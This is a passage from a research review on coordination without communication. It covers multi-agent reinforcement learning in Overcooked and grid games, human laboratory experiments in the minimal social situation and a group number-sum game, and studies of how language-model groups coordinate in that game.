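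### One partner and many kitchens

An agent that has practised on enough tasks may need no further training for a new one. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) trained agents on between 1 and 10,000 computer-generated levels of four games, then tested them on 100 new levels. The gap between scores on old and new levels almost disappeared at about 1,000 training levels. On new levels of Overcooked, a pair did better when either agent had trained on more levels.

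McKee and colleagues also varied the number of training partners, but on a single level. In Overcooked, going from one agent to a group of two brought most of the gain. In a game about avoiding collisions in traffic, larger groups made no difference.

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) asked whether varied tasks could also prepare an agent for new partners. In their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, an agent practises only with itself, but in a different layout each episode.

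The first test used a grid where two agents earn a reward by standing on different green squares. In the fixed layout, both squares are equally far from both agents, so there are two equally good plans. A perfect partner would score 0.955 out of 1 there, because reaching a square takes three steps. Agents trained on random layouts, but never on the fixed one, scored 0.931 in it with partners from other runs. They scored 0.966 on 100 other new layouts. Agents trained with varied partners in the fixed layout failed when the squares moved.

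Varied layouts probably help because arbitrary habits work less well in them. A habit such as "the red agent goes up" works in one symmetrical layout, but in a random layout the red agent may be much closer to the lower square. Distance then often determines which square each agent should go to.

This still leaves some arbitrary choices. Jha and colleagues added two pink squares, so the agents could occupy either both green squares or both pink ones. With four equally good plans in the fixed layout, the agents' score with new partners fell to 0.404. That was still better than the 0.251 scored by agents trained in that layout with varied partners. The drop fits the result in Zhang and colleagues' game, where varied goal squares alone did not prepare agents for new partners.

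For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and places the pots, plates, onions and delivery points at random, making sure the cooks can reach what they need. It also rotates about half of the kitchens. The agents trained for 3 billion steps without seeing the five standard kitchens themselves.

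In those five kitchens, they averaged 130.5 with partners from other training runs, more than agents that had trained there. The comparison included fictitious co-play and E3T, which makes the practice partner act partly at random and trains a network to predict its actions. In 100 other new kitchens, agents trained by either method scored 0 every time. Further training in one standard kitchen raised the agents' scores there but lowered their scores in new kitchens.

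The zeros show that an agent learns little about other kitchens from practising in one, but not that varied partners are useless, because those agents practised with varied partners in only one kitchen. Jha and colleagues tried E3T across generated kitchens, but it scored only 28.2 in the standard five. They suspect that it needed a larger network and longer training.

They also recruited 80 people, 40 for each of two standard kitchens. Agents trained across kitchens scored significantly higher with people than fictitious co-play agents did, but lower than E3T agents, though both of those had trained in the test kitchen. People still rated the agents trained across kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating than either, and these agents bumped into people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that giving way to a person can lower the score if the person is playing badly.

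Jha and colleagues interpret avoiding collisions as a general norm that carries over to new partners. But wider experience could explain much of the improvement without any general norm. Gessler and colleagues had found that most failures with new partners in these kitchens came from unfamiliar states, and varied layouts expose an agent to many more states. In one kitchen, the self-play agents followed fixed routes, some clockwise and some counterclockwise, while agents trained across kitchens used the floor more evenly.

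### Many partners in many kitchens

Zhang and colleagues later combined the two kinds of variety in a method they call Cross-Environment Co-Play. They first train six partners across generated kitchens and save early, middle and late versions of each. The main agent then practises with all these versions, also across generated kitchens. It must also predict the next state of the game from its experience and its own next action, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move.

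When paired with partners from other runs, the resulting agents scored higher than those from Cross-Environment Cooperation in the five standard kitchens and in 100 new ones. Their scores dropped clearly without the prediction task. The method also uses more training, since the main agent and its six partners each train for 3 billion steps.

In one study, 73 people each played 200 steps with each of six kinds of agent. Zhang and colleagues' agents earned the most, and people rated them the most adaptable. The study did not include E3T, a method that had outscored Cross-Environment Cooperation when paired with people a year earlier.

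The researchers could tell from an agent's hidden state whether its partner was an early, middle or late version, and they became more accurate as the episode went on. The agent also used this information. For example, when one pot needs a single onion before it can cook and a nearer pot needs two, the agent fills the pot that is almost ready if its partner is weak, but puts its onion in the nearer pot and leaves the rest to the partner if the partner is skilled. Zhang and colleagues note that the hidden state captures a partner's general skill better than its specific intentions.

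### Partners with different goals

In all these kitchens, both cooks want soup, but Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, study partners that may want something else. Each agent is rewarded only for its own goals, so these are not common-payoff games. In one game, each corner of a grid is worth either 1 or 0 to an agent, which gets that reward only if both agents go there. The centre gives a reward of 0.2 to an agent that goes alone. An agent should therefore head for a corner it wants only if the chance its partner will join it is above 0.2.

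Their method, GRILL, separates choosing a goal from pursuing it. One network sorts unlabelled recordings of scripted agents by type of goal, and another learns how to pursue each type. Reinforcement learning is then needed only to choose the goal. The researchers compared GRILL with a standard learning method and with LIAM and OMG, which both model the partner.

GRILL outscored all three, by a wide margin in a fruit-collecting game, where it chose worthwhile goals over 90% of the time whether the partners shared all, some or none of their goals. In the corner game, all methods did much worse when the partners had no goals in common. The standard method then went to the centre less than 30% of the time, even though that was the only way it could earn a reward.

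In these tests, the agent saw a list of its partner's goals with random errors of variance 0.05 added, so the goals were not really hidden. If 1 marks a goal the partner has and 0 marks a goal it lacks, rounding a single reading to 0 or 1 gives the right answer about 98.7% of the time. At a variance of 1, this drops to 69%.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues then made the fruit game harder by increasing the errors. A version of GRILL that also learns to predict the partner's actions scored 5.5% more than the basic version at a variance of 0.05, and 95.2% more at a variance of 1. The advantage was largest, at 142.6%, when the researchers removed the list entirely, which left the partner's actions as the only clue to its goals.

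### Taking what one knows about a partner to a new task

A partner's goals may change from one job to the next, but its abilities often don't. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, have an agent estimate what its partner can do and use the estimate in later tasks. The agent knows the goal and the rewards. After each task, it works as follows:

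1. It draws 500 possible lists of abilities at random.
2. For each list, it plans how the pair would have done the task.
3. It keeps the lists whose plans closely match what happened.
4. It credits the partner with each ability that appears in more than half of the lists it has kept so far.

In a simulated household, the partner could have up to 20 abilities, such as picking things up in the bedroom, and could overrule the robot whenever their plans conflicted. At first the partner overruled about 75% of the robot's actions. After five tasks, this fell below 30% with a partner that could do almost everything, and below 5% with one that could handle objects in only two rooms. A robot that assumed its partner could do everything never corrected its estimate, and a robot that assumed its partner had only the abilities already observed was slower to learn.

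The researchers also combined three kitchens and three recipes into nine Overcooked tasks. After five tasks, the agent misjudged 18% to 20% of its partner's ten abilities. On the other four tasks, more of its planned actions were possible than those of an agent that assumed a fully able partner. But two of the three kinds of partner overruled it about as often as before. Several plans were equally good, and an agent can't predict from its partner's abilities alone which one the partner will follow.

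People varied even more. In 225 games that 15 people played with some abilities switched off, the agent often found no matching plan. A version that considers up to 50 plans for each list lowered the error rates for the three sets of restrictions from 49%, 75% and 46% to 29%, 39% and 27%. These results are still weak compared with simply assuming that the partner has all ten abilities. Going by the list of abilities, the first and third sets each remove three, so that assumption would be wrong for about 30% of them.

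### New tasks and hidden tasks

These studies differ in what they change and in what they show the agent.

| Study | Partner in the test | Task in the test | What the agent must infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and colleagues | Same team | New layout, size or penalty, after further training | Unseen parts of the layout, or the penalty |
| McKee and colleagues | Familiar or new | New level | Unseen parts of the level (in Overcooked) |
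| Jha and colleagues | New | New kitchen, in full view | The partner's behaviour |
| Zhang and colleagues | Familiar or new | Familiar or new positions of goals or equipment | The partner's behaviour |
| Taylor-Davies and colleagues | From the range used in training | Familiar | The partner's goals, with or without a noisy list |
| Tisnikar and colleagues | Same partner throughout | New goal or recipe, known to the agent | The partner's abilities |

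A good score on a new task may mean only that the task is much like the old ones. Jha and colleagues' generated kitchens all have the walls of a standard kitchen, and the soup, the rules and the reward never change. An agent that has learned to find an onion and put it in a pot can do so in any of them. This is an advance on agents that fail when someone moves the pot, but it does not show that the agent could work out what to cook. The kitchens with hidden recipes in OvercookedV2 would test whether it could, and Zhang and colleagues suggest benchmarks of this kind for future work.

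A good score with new partners can also be misleading if every training run produced the same habit, such as circling the kitchen clockwise. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents trained by different methods, and their own agents did about as well as agents trained with varied partners.

The penalty for failed pushes in Schäfer and colleagues' box game comes closest to a hidden target, because the agents can learn of it only from their rewards. But those agents kept the same teammates and had millions of steps to adjust. None of these studies paired an agent with an unfamiliar partner and also changed the reward without telling the agent.

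## Laboratory experiments with people

Volunteers in a laboratory have about an hour to practise, whereas simulated agents can practise for millions of rounds. In the experiments that give volunteers the least information, they see only their own rewards and do not know that they have a partner.

### Two people with two buttons each

In 1956, Sidowski, Wyckoff and Tabory put pairs of college students in separate booths. Each student had two buttons, a points counter and electrodes on one hand, and tried to earn as many points as possible. One button gave the student in the other booth a point, and the second gave that student an electric shock. Neither student knew that anyone else was taking part. Researchers call this the minimal social situation. *Development of Cooperation Between Children in the Minimal Social Situation* (Siegel, 1976) reviews the early experiments.

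Both players do best if each keeps pressing the button that rewards the other, and that pair of buttons is the hidden target. Neither gains by punishing the partner, though this is not strictly a common-payoff game because the players receive separate rewards. A player can't find their own half of the target by comparing their two buttons, because whether they get a shock depends only on which button the partner pressed.

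In 1959, Thibaut and Kelley proposed that people solve the problem with a "win-stay, lose-change" rule. A player repeats the last press after a reward and switches buttons after a punishment. Suppose both players follow the rule and always press at the same time. In the table, R means a player rewards the partner and P means the player punishes the partner.

| Round 1 (A, B) | Round 2 | Round 3 |
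|---|---|---|
| R, R | R, R | R, R |
| P, P | R, R | R, R |
| R, P | P, P | R, R |
| P, R | P, P | R, R |

In the third row, A rewards B and gets a shock in return. A switches to punishing, while B, who won a point, keeps punishing. Both then get a shock and switch, and from round 3 on they always reward each other. If the first presses are random, the pair reaches mutual reward in 2.25 rounds on average, and neither player needs to know that the other exists.

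The rule fails if the players take turns and each feels the result of the other's press before making their own. Suppose again that A starts by rewarding B, and B punishes A.

1. A switches and punishes B. B switches and rewards A.
2. A has been rewarded, so A punishes B again. B switches and punishes A.
3. A switches and rewards B. B has been rewarded, so B punishes A again.

The players are now back where they started. Every opening except mutual reward leads into this cycle, in which each player wins only one round in three, compared with the half they would win by pressing at random.

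In 1962, Kelley and three colleagues compared pressing buttons simultaneously with taking turns. Pairs who knew nothing about each other did better when they pressed simultaneously, and a control group showed that the longer wait for feedback was not the reason. Among pairs who knew how the buttons worked, those who took turns solved the problem as often as those who pressed simultaneously, but more slowly.

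### What participants actually did

Real pairs coordinated much more slowly than the rule implies. *Learning to cooperate without awareness in multiplayer minimal social situations* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2010) reports that players in the early experiments typically chose the rewarding button about 75% of the time after 200 rounds, and only a few pairs settled on it completely. In two of Kelley's conditions, 11 of 30 pairs and 12 of 22 pairs reached a stable solution.

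The early evidence has other weaknesses. In *Learning under minimal information*, Mitropoulos (2000) points out that players in the first experiments could press whenever they liked and did so hundreds of times in a few minutes, while an experimenter tried to write down the counts every 30 seconds. Mitropoulos also doubts that the players remained unaware of each other, although they told interviewers afterwards that they had suspected nothing.

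Colman and colleagues repeated the experiment on networked computers, added random delays to hide the link between players, and paid 5 pence for each reward. None of the 85 participants guessed that other people were involved. Over 200 rounds, the ten pairs raised their share of rewarding choices from 57% in the first quarter to 67% in the last. This is weak evidence of learning because a standard comparison of the four quarters narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.09), though a more sensitive analysis of the round-by-round trend found a significant rise.

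The players followed only half of the rule. After a reward, those in pairs wrongly switched 29% of the time at first and 16% by the end. After a round without a reward, they stayed or switched about equally often. A pair that tossed a coin after each loss but always stayed after a win would still reach mutual reward in 8 rounds on average. Switching after a win is more harmful. If each player does it 20% of the time, a pair that has found mutual reward leaves it in the next round with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

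Some pairs succeed without appearing to use the win-stay, lose-change rule. Siegel tested 19 pairs of children in the first three years of school, and ten learned to reward each other without help. The children's choices fitted the rule only about half the time, as random presses would, and this share did not rise significantly. Siegel concludes that the children were trying out a variety of rules. When the rule was explained to five of the unsuccessful pairs, four solved the problem immediately.

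### Larger groups

In the larger version of the game, the players form a ring, and each rewards or punishes the next player along. Write dᵢ = 1 if player i punishes and dᵢ = 0 if player i rewards. Under win-stay, lose-change, a player switches exactly when the previous player in the ring has punished them, so

new dᵢ = dᵢ + dᵢ₋₁, counting 1 + 1 as 0.

Applying this twice gives dᵢ + dᵢ₋₂, and applying it four times gives dᵢ + dᵢ₋₄. In a group of four, the player four places back is player i, so the result is dᵢ + dᵢ = 0 for everyone. Any group of four should therefore reach mutual reward by round 5. Coleman, Colman and Thomas proved in 1990 that the rule always succeeds when the number of players is a power of two. With an odd number of players, it succeeds only if all make the same choice in round 1.

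People did almost the opposite. In a 1970 experiment by Smith and Murdoch, 11 of 32 groups of three solved the problem, but none of the 32 groups of four did. In Colman and colleagues' experiment, groups of three, four and six all kept making rewarding choices close to 50% of the time and showed no sign of learning.

Mistakes explain why groups of four fail. Suppose one player has just punished the next by mistake, and players wrongly switch after 20% of wins and wrongly stay after 50% of losses. A pair returns to mutual reward by the shortest route with probability 0.8 × 0.5³ = 0.10. A group of four has to make 16 correct choices in a row, seven after wins and nine after losses, so its probability is 0.8⁷ × 0.5⁹ ≈ 0.0004. Colman and colleagues simulated players who started with these error rates and slowly improved. Pairs rose from 54% to 67%, while groups of four stayed at about 50%. The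 researchers chose the error rates to fit their data, but they used the same rates for every group size, so the difference between pairs and larger groups is still informative.

Colman and colleagues tested only five groups of four in this experiment. If a quarter of all such groups could learn the game, five groups chosen at random would all fail 24% of the time. Bad luck is a much less plausible explanation for Smith and Murdoch's 32 failures, which would have a probability of 0.01% under the same assumption.

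### Telling players how the game works

In *An Experiment on the Value of Structural Information* (Mitropoulos, 2001), all players knew that they had a fixed partner for 100 rounds, and saw only their own payoffs. Some also knew that each player had one action that gave the other a point and one that gave nothing, but not which was which. Of the 14 pairs with this extra information, 13 coordinated, compared with 7 of the 17 pairs without it. The difference is large enough to be convincing even with 31 pairs.

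Players with the information were more likely to say afterwards that they had stayed after a win or changed after a loss. The others more often described choosing at random or alternating between actions. But even the informed players in successful pairs stayed after a win only about half the time before they coordinated, so Mitropoulos could not confidently attribute their success to the rule.

When Colman and colleagues told new participants only that their computers were linked and that others might affect their payments, pairs did no better than before. In another experiment, players could discuss the task every ten rounds, and learned after round 30 that other members of the group affected their payoffs. In groups of three, the share of rewarding choices then rose from 43% in rounds 31 to 40 to 76% in the last ten rounds. Two of the five groups cooperated perfectly, apparently because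 they had worked out the game. Groups of four still showed no clear improvement. In a separate experiment with payments of up to £1 a round, neither size of group showed clear learning.

Preventing players from receiving rewards and punishments at the same time can help more than making the rewards and punishments larger. In 1976, Powers, Riddle and Phillips tested groups of three in which each player's button rewarded or punished both of the others, so a player could receive both at once. None of the six groups solved the task. The researchers then withheld all points until the three players' choices agreed, and all six new groups succeeded.

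### Adding up to a hidden number

In *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, Roberts and Goldstone (2011) showed that people in groups much larger than two coordinated silently when everyone saw the same result. They used a number-sum game called Group Binary Search. Colman and colleagues' conclusion that groups larger than two cannot rely on coordination without explicit communication therefore seems too broad.

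A computer secretly picks a number from 51 to 100. In each round, every player privately enters a guess from 0 to 50, and the computer compares the sum of the guesses with the hidden number. All players then see the same feedback, which is either a direction ("too high") or the exact error ("too high by 17"). They never see one another's guesses or the sum. The game ends when the sum equals the hidden number, or after 15 rounds.

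Roberts and Goldstone recruited 106 students in 18 groups. Nine groups had two or three players, five had four to seven, and the other four had 10, 16, 17 and 17. Each group played ten games, alternating between the two kinds of feedback. The students could not talk, but they sat in the same room and could see how many players there were. They received course credit instead of money and could leave sooner if they solved the games quickly.

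The table shows the average number of rounds per game, counting each unsolved game as 15 rounds. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) calculated these averages when it reanalysed the data to compare people with language models.

| Players | Exact error | Direction only |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 4.34 | 9.29 |
| 4–7 | 8.72 | 10.84 |
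| 10–17 | 11.05 | 12.85 |

Roberts and Goldstone's own table gives lower averages for direction-only games (6.78, 9.78 and 11.95), probably because it leaves out unsolved games. In both sets of averages, larger groups took longer, and groups told the exact error finished faster. Even the smallest groups were much slower than a lone player, who would need two rounds with the exact error and, by repeatedly halving the range, just under five on average with only a direction.

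The groups improved with practice. Maini and colleagues report that players needed fewer rounds with each successive game using the same kind of feedback, on average 0.91 fewer with directions and 0.57 fewer with exact errors. The hidden number changed every game, so the players must have learned something about how to adjust their guesses. But they stayed in the same group for all ten games, so they may have learned the habits of their particular partners. Roberts and Goldstone suggest changing the groups' membership to test this.

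### Why it helps if some players stay put

Let e be the error, meaning the hidden number minus the sum of the guesses. If each of N players changes their guess by a share g of the error, the sum moves by Nge, and the new error is

e − Nge = (1 − Ng)e.

The error shrinks only if 1 − Ng lies between −1 and 1, so g must be between 0 and 2/N. With 17 players, each player must correct by less than 12% of the error.

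Suppose three players each guess 20 and the hidden number is 90. Their sum is 60, which is too low by 30. If each makes the full correction (g = 1), they all guess 50 and the sum is 150, which is too high by 60. The error has been multiplied by 1 − 3 = −2. Each should now subtract 60 but can go no lower than 0, so the sum drops to 0. They then alternate between 50 and 0 until the game ends. With g = 1/3, each would have added 10 and the group would have reached 90 on the second guess.

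An equal split requires all players to divide the error by the group size and trust the others to do the same. When the error divided evenly, only 14.9% of players in small groups and none in large groups made the equal correction.

A simpler solution is for some players to keep their guesses fixed. If only k players react, the error is multiplied by 1 − kg, so it shrinks as long as g is below 2/k. In the example, one player could add the whole 30 while the other two stayed at 20. If 17 players each correct by a fifth of the error, the error grows by a factor of 2.4 and changes sign. If 12 of them keep their guesses fixed, the other five remove the error completely.

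Steady players also make the sum more predictable, which matters because the sum has to be exactly right. If k players react and their adjustments vary independently, each with standard deviation s, the sum varies with standard deviation s√k, which is 4.1s for 17 reacting players and 2.2s for five. When feedback gives only the direction of the error, a single reacting player can search by repeatedly halving the range of possible guesses, provided the others' guesses leave the answer within that range.

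The players still have to settle who reacts, and nothing in the rules favors one person over another. If each of 17 players made the full correction with probability 1/17, exactly one would do so in 38% of rounds. Once some people have become reactive and others steady, they don't have to solve this problem again if they keep those roles. The roles are then a convention, much like those of leader and follower in the lever game.

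### The roles people took

Groups usually corrected less than the full error. Maini and colleagues found that, with exact feedback, they corrected about 77% of it on average across the three size ranges, which would leave 23% after each round. Players also reduced their adjustments by an average of 1.55 points when the feedback changed direction, compared with 0.11 when it stayed the same. In Roberts and Goldstone's simulations of direction-only games, players who reduced their adjustments only after such a change took 10.29 rounds, close to the human average of 10.51. Simulated players whose adjustments shrank regardless of the feedback took 12.00 rounds.

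In large groups, some players kept their guesses steady while others kept reacting. Maini and colleagues found that 19% of players in large groups never changed their guess during a game with exact feedback, compared with 12% in medium groups and 4% in small ones. Many players in large groups told Roberts and Goldstone that they had stopped reacting near the target because they expected someone else to do it. If everyone had reasoned this way, the group would have been stuck. In each large group, at least one person moved the wrong way to try to cancel out the overreaction they expected from others, and the researchers calculate that this slowed the groups down.

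Large groups finished sooner in games where their members differed more in how strongly they reacted (p = 0.012). This fits the formula, but the p-value matches an analysis that treats the 40 games as independent. They came from only four groups, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 40 independent games. Nobody assigned the roles, so practice could have made the groups both faster and more specialised without one causing the other. In small groups, members became more alike over the ten games, and how much they differed did not predict how fast the group finished.

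Roberts and Goldstone compare their game to a potluck dinner, where guests must bring enough food without bringing far too much. Unlike the players, though, guests can usually ask one another what they are bringing, and a little extra food doesn't ruin the dinner. The researchers expect players not to specialise if the sum only has to be close to the hidden number.

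## Language-model groups guessing a hidden total

In large human groups playing the number-sum game, some players kept their guesses fixed while others reacted. Maini and colleagues tested whether groups of language models would do the same. They used the same number of groups as Roberts and Goldstone, with the same sizes of two to 17 players, and kept the limit of 15 rounds per game. In most groups, every player was a separate copy of the same model. Each copy saw only the group's feedback and its own earlier guesses.

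The models were DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. All except DeepSeek-V3.1 played some games answering straight away and others thinking step by step first. Some groups mixed DeepSeek-V3, Gemini and Llama. The table shows the average number of rounds per game, counting each unsolved game as 15 rounds.

| Players | 2–3 players, exact error | 2–3 players, direction only | 10–17 players, exact error | 10–17 players, direction only |
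|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 14.7 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 5.4 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 5.1 | 6.7 | 12.0 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.2 | 8.9 | 11.6 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step by step | 9.0 | 8.1 | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.3 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 10.3 | 7.2 | 14.8 | 14.1 |
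| Mixed models | 13.9 | 8.4 | 15.0 | 14.1 |

Maini and colleagues conclude that model groups generally did worse than people, but this depended on the feedback. When players learned the exact error, small human groups needed 4.34 rounds and no model matched them. When players learned only its direction, small human groups needed 9.29 rounds and every model group was faster. Gemini and Llama without step-by-step thinking were quicker when they succeeded, but they solved about 70% of these games, compared with 86% for people.

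Groups of four to seven show the same split. People solved 48% of the direction-only games, and every kind of model group solved at least as many. DeepSeek-V3 solved all 25 when it thought step by step. In games that gave the exact error, people solved 64%, and only the two DeepSeek versions that reasoned first did better, solving 80% and 72%. In the largest groups, people solved 10 of the 20 games that gave the exact error, and the best model solved 9.

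The models fall behind humans mostly when they get more information. Knowing the exact error cut the average number of rounds that small human groups needed by more than half. It saved Gemini less than two rounds when the model answered straight away, and it made Llama and the mixed groups slower.

### Overshooting and never settling

Maini and colleagues measured how much the sum changed after each exact error. A slope of −1 means the group cancelled the error completely. The average slope was −0.767 for people and −1.386 for models, so when the sum was 10 too high, people typically lowered it by about 8 and models by about 14.

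A group with the average slope of −1.386 could still succeed. Each correction would multiply the error by −0.386, so a sum that starts 40 too high would next be about 15 too low, then 6 too high, 2 too low and 1 too high. But some groups had slopes much further from −1. In groups of four to seven, Gemini with step-by-step reasoning had a slope of −1.92. At that rate, an error of 40 becomes an error of 37 in the other direction, and is still about 12 after all 14 corrections. These groups solved 12% of their games. Llama's slopes were almost as steep, and its groups solved 0% and 4%. DeepSeek-V3 with step-by-step reasoning had a slope of −1.27 and solved 80%.

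The slope also doesn't capture what happens close to the target, where guesses have to be whole numbers. Suppose two copies of a model are 1 short. If both add 1, they are 1 over, and if both then subtract 1, they are 1 short again. To hit the target, one has to add 1 while the other repeats its guess. DeepSeek-V3, answering straight away in small groups, failed in 13 of its 44 exact-error games, and those 13 ended only 1.2 away from the target on average.

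A longer reasoning trace from DeepSeek-V3.1 shows how identical behaviour can work when the error divides evenly between the players. The model recalled an earlier two-player game in which the sum was 34 too low and it had raised its guess by half the error, from 25 to 42. A partner doing the same would have brought the sum from 50 to the target of 84. Two players guessing whole numbers could not have split an error of 35 equally.

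Larger groups can reach fewer of the possible targets by all guessing the same number. If 17 players do this, the sum is a multiple of 17, and only 51, 68 and 85 lie in the target range. Maini and colleagues found that copies of the same model made very similar and sometimes identical guesses. This may be why DeepSeek-V3 solved only one game in 20 in the largest groups, even though it under-corrected there, with a slope of −0.52.

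The models also changed their guesses far more often than people did. Almost all of them changed at the start of a game, as many people did, but most were still changing near the end. No model player kept the same guess for a whole game. The models also did not clearly improve from one game to the next, whichever feedback they got. Gemini, when it used step-by-step reasoning and received exact errors as feedback, got slower by 0.89 rounds per game.

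Maini and colleagues tried several ways to make the players less alike. Giving the copies different temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) made little difference in most cases. Mixing models produced more varied guesses but no better results. In another test, the researchers prompted each player to develop a consistent role different from everyone else's and included the group's sum in the feedback. With these changes, small groups became slower in five of six comparisons.

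One likely reason is that copies with the same instructions choose the same "unique" role. They could have avoided this by using the letter that the prompt gave each player. A rule such as "player A reacts and the others stay" would have worked, but only if each copy expected the others to follow it too.

### Training a model to keep its guess

To test whether constant switching was part of the problem, Maini and colleagues trained another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to keep its guess more often. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model writes many answers to the same prompt and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

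A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the answers. An answer that kept the previous guess scored 1 if it gave a coherent reason, such as avoiding an overreaction by the group, 0 if it confused the player's own guess with the group's sum, and −0.25 if its reasoning was missing or contradicted the guess. An answer that changed the guess always scored 0. The score did not depend on whether the group reached its target.

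Over the course of training, the model went from almost never keeping its guess to almost always keeping it. Maini and colleagues saved versions along the way and had groups of each version play with exact errors. Versions that kept their guess some of the time often solved more games than the others, and in the fewest rounds.

A simple model shows why. Suppose each of five players either keeps its guess or corrects the whole error. The group hits the target only if exactly one player makes the correction. If each player independently keeps its guess with probability s, this happens with probability 5(1 − s)s⁴.

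| Probability of keeping the guess | Chance that exactly one of five players moves |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20% |
| 1 | 0% |

For N players, the best probability of keeping the same guess is 1 − 1/N, so players in larger groups should change their guesses less often. For two players, this probability is 1/2, as in the lever game's coin toss.

The experiment is better evidence about switching than the comparison with people, because it changes one model instead of comparing different kinds of player. But training may also have changed other behaviour, and each result comes from only 15 games. The model also learned to stay more often in general rather than to recognise when staying would help. *LLMs and Episodic memory*, from Indiana University, where the study was done, describes further work on training that rewards adaptability and complementary roles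 as well as stability.

### Telling complementary guesses from similar ones

Success rates alone don't show whether the players in a group have taken different roles. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, developed tests for this using the number-sum game. The main experiment used groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1, which learned only whether their sum was too high or too low and did not know how many players there were. Riedl's 2026 web summary gives an example with a target of 55. If all ten players guess 5, the sum is 50, and if all ten guess 6, it is 60. Players who all change their guesses together will swing between 50 and 60, but the group would reach 55 if five players guessed 5 and five guessed 6.

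Riedl compared three prompts, with 200 groups for each:

- The plain prompt explained the game and told players to use binary search, guessing the midpoint of the range that the feedback had left open.
- The persona prompt added a short biography for each player, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- The third prompt kept the personas and told players to think step by step about what others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing, and adjust to complement the group.

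The tests use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the amount needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain how to divide the information that two players' guesses, X₁ and X₂, carry about an outcome Y:

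I(X₁, X₂; Y) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundant + synergistic.

Unique information is available from only one of the players. Redundant information is available from either of them, and synergistic information only from both together.

Suppose that two players each guess low or high at random, and the group hits its target if one guesses low and the other high. One guess gives no information about whether they succeeded, but both together determine it, so the guesses complement each other and carry one bit of synergistic information. Now suppose that the players merely move together, always making the same guess, and the outcome is whether the sum is low or high. Either guess alone determines the outcome, so the one bit is redundant.

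Researchers can measure what each player's guess reveals and what both reveal together, but these three measurements are too few to determine the four unknowns. They need a further rule to define one of the four, and they often set the redundant part equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y).

Riedl's first test applies this division to every pair of players and asks how well their current guesses predict their next ones. The second looks at the whole group:

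score = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is player k's guess. A positive score means that the group's error carries more information about the next error than the individual guesses do when the information in each is added up. The score falls when players move together. If ten players always guess alike, and each guess carries one bit about the next error, the score is 1 − 10 = −9. A negative score therefore does not rule out complementary behaviour.

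The third test measures how well three players' guesses together predict the group's next error, and how much better they predict it than the most informative pair's guesses do.

Small samples can make unrelated guesses look connected, so Riedl repeated the measurements on shuffled data. One shuffle swaps the guesses among the players within each round, which keeps the sum the same but removes any lasting personal roles. The other rearranges the rounds in short blocks to break up longer patterns over time. If the players coordinate, the original data should score higher than the shuffled versions.

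Players can also look coordinated just because they all react to the same feedback. Riedl therefore removed steady trends from each player's guesses in some tests, and in others compared the players with simulated ones that each ran the same binary search, ignoring the others in their group. Groups of these simulated players solved the game only when the target was divisible by the number of players.

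### What the three prompts changed

The prompts did not significantly change how often GPT-4.1 groups succeeded. Riedl still found signs of synergy with all three prompts, and argues that the third made the players a more integrated group.

The evidence for synergy is mixed. On the second test, only about 3.5% of groups scored significantly higher than their shuffled data, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. When Riedl combined all the groups, the result was highly significant, but this is hard to interpret given the low rate among individual groups. A separate analysis found typical scores above zero with every prompt, most clearly with the plain prompt and least clearly with the third (p = 0.02).

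On the pairwise test, 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% of those with personas and 18% of those with the third prompt showed significant synergy. These figures do not fit the web summary's claim that the third prompt produced the strongest capacity for synergy.

A different analysis can reverse the order. Riedl's main tests sorted guesses into two categories, low and high. With three categories and steady trends removed, the pairwise test detected synergy with the plain and persona prompts but not with the third. When Riedl used the simulated players as the baseline instead, only the third prompt passed. Riedl considers this baseline stricter because it removes whatever players would do without considering one another. Riedl and Rosas warn that such findings depend on the researcher's choice of parts, outcome, timescale and definition of redundancy.

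The third prompt had its clearest effect on the trio test. It was the only prompt with which three players' guesses predicted the group's next error significantly better than chance (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). But the third player's guesses added almost no information beyond the best pair's. Riedl concludes that the stability came from players aligning with the group's overall signal. In terms of the two pairs above, these players had become more predictable together, which doesn't mean they had divided the work.

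Riedl also looked for roles by using a statistical model to test, for each group, whether some players consistently guessed higher than others or changed their guesses at different speeds. Personas made such differences more common, and the third prompt made them more common still. Players given the third prompt were told to consider who was guessing high or low and to complement them, so it is unclear how much of the difference between them was spontaneous. It did not matter which personas were in a group or how diverse they were.

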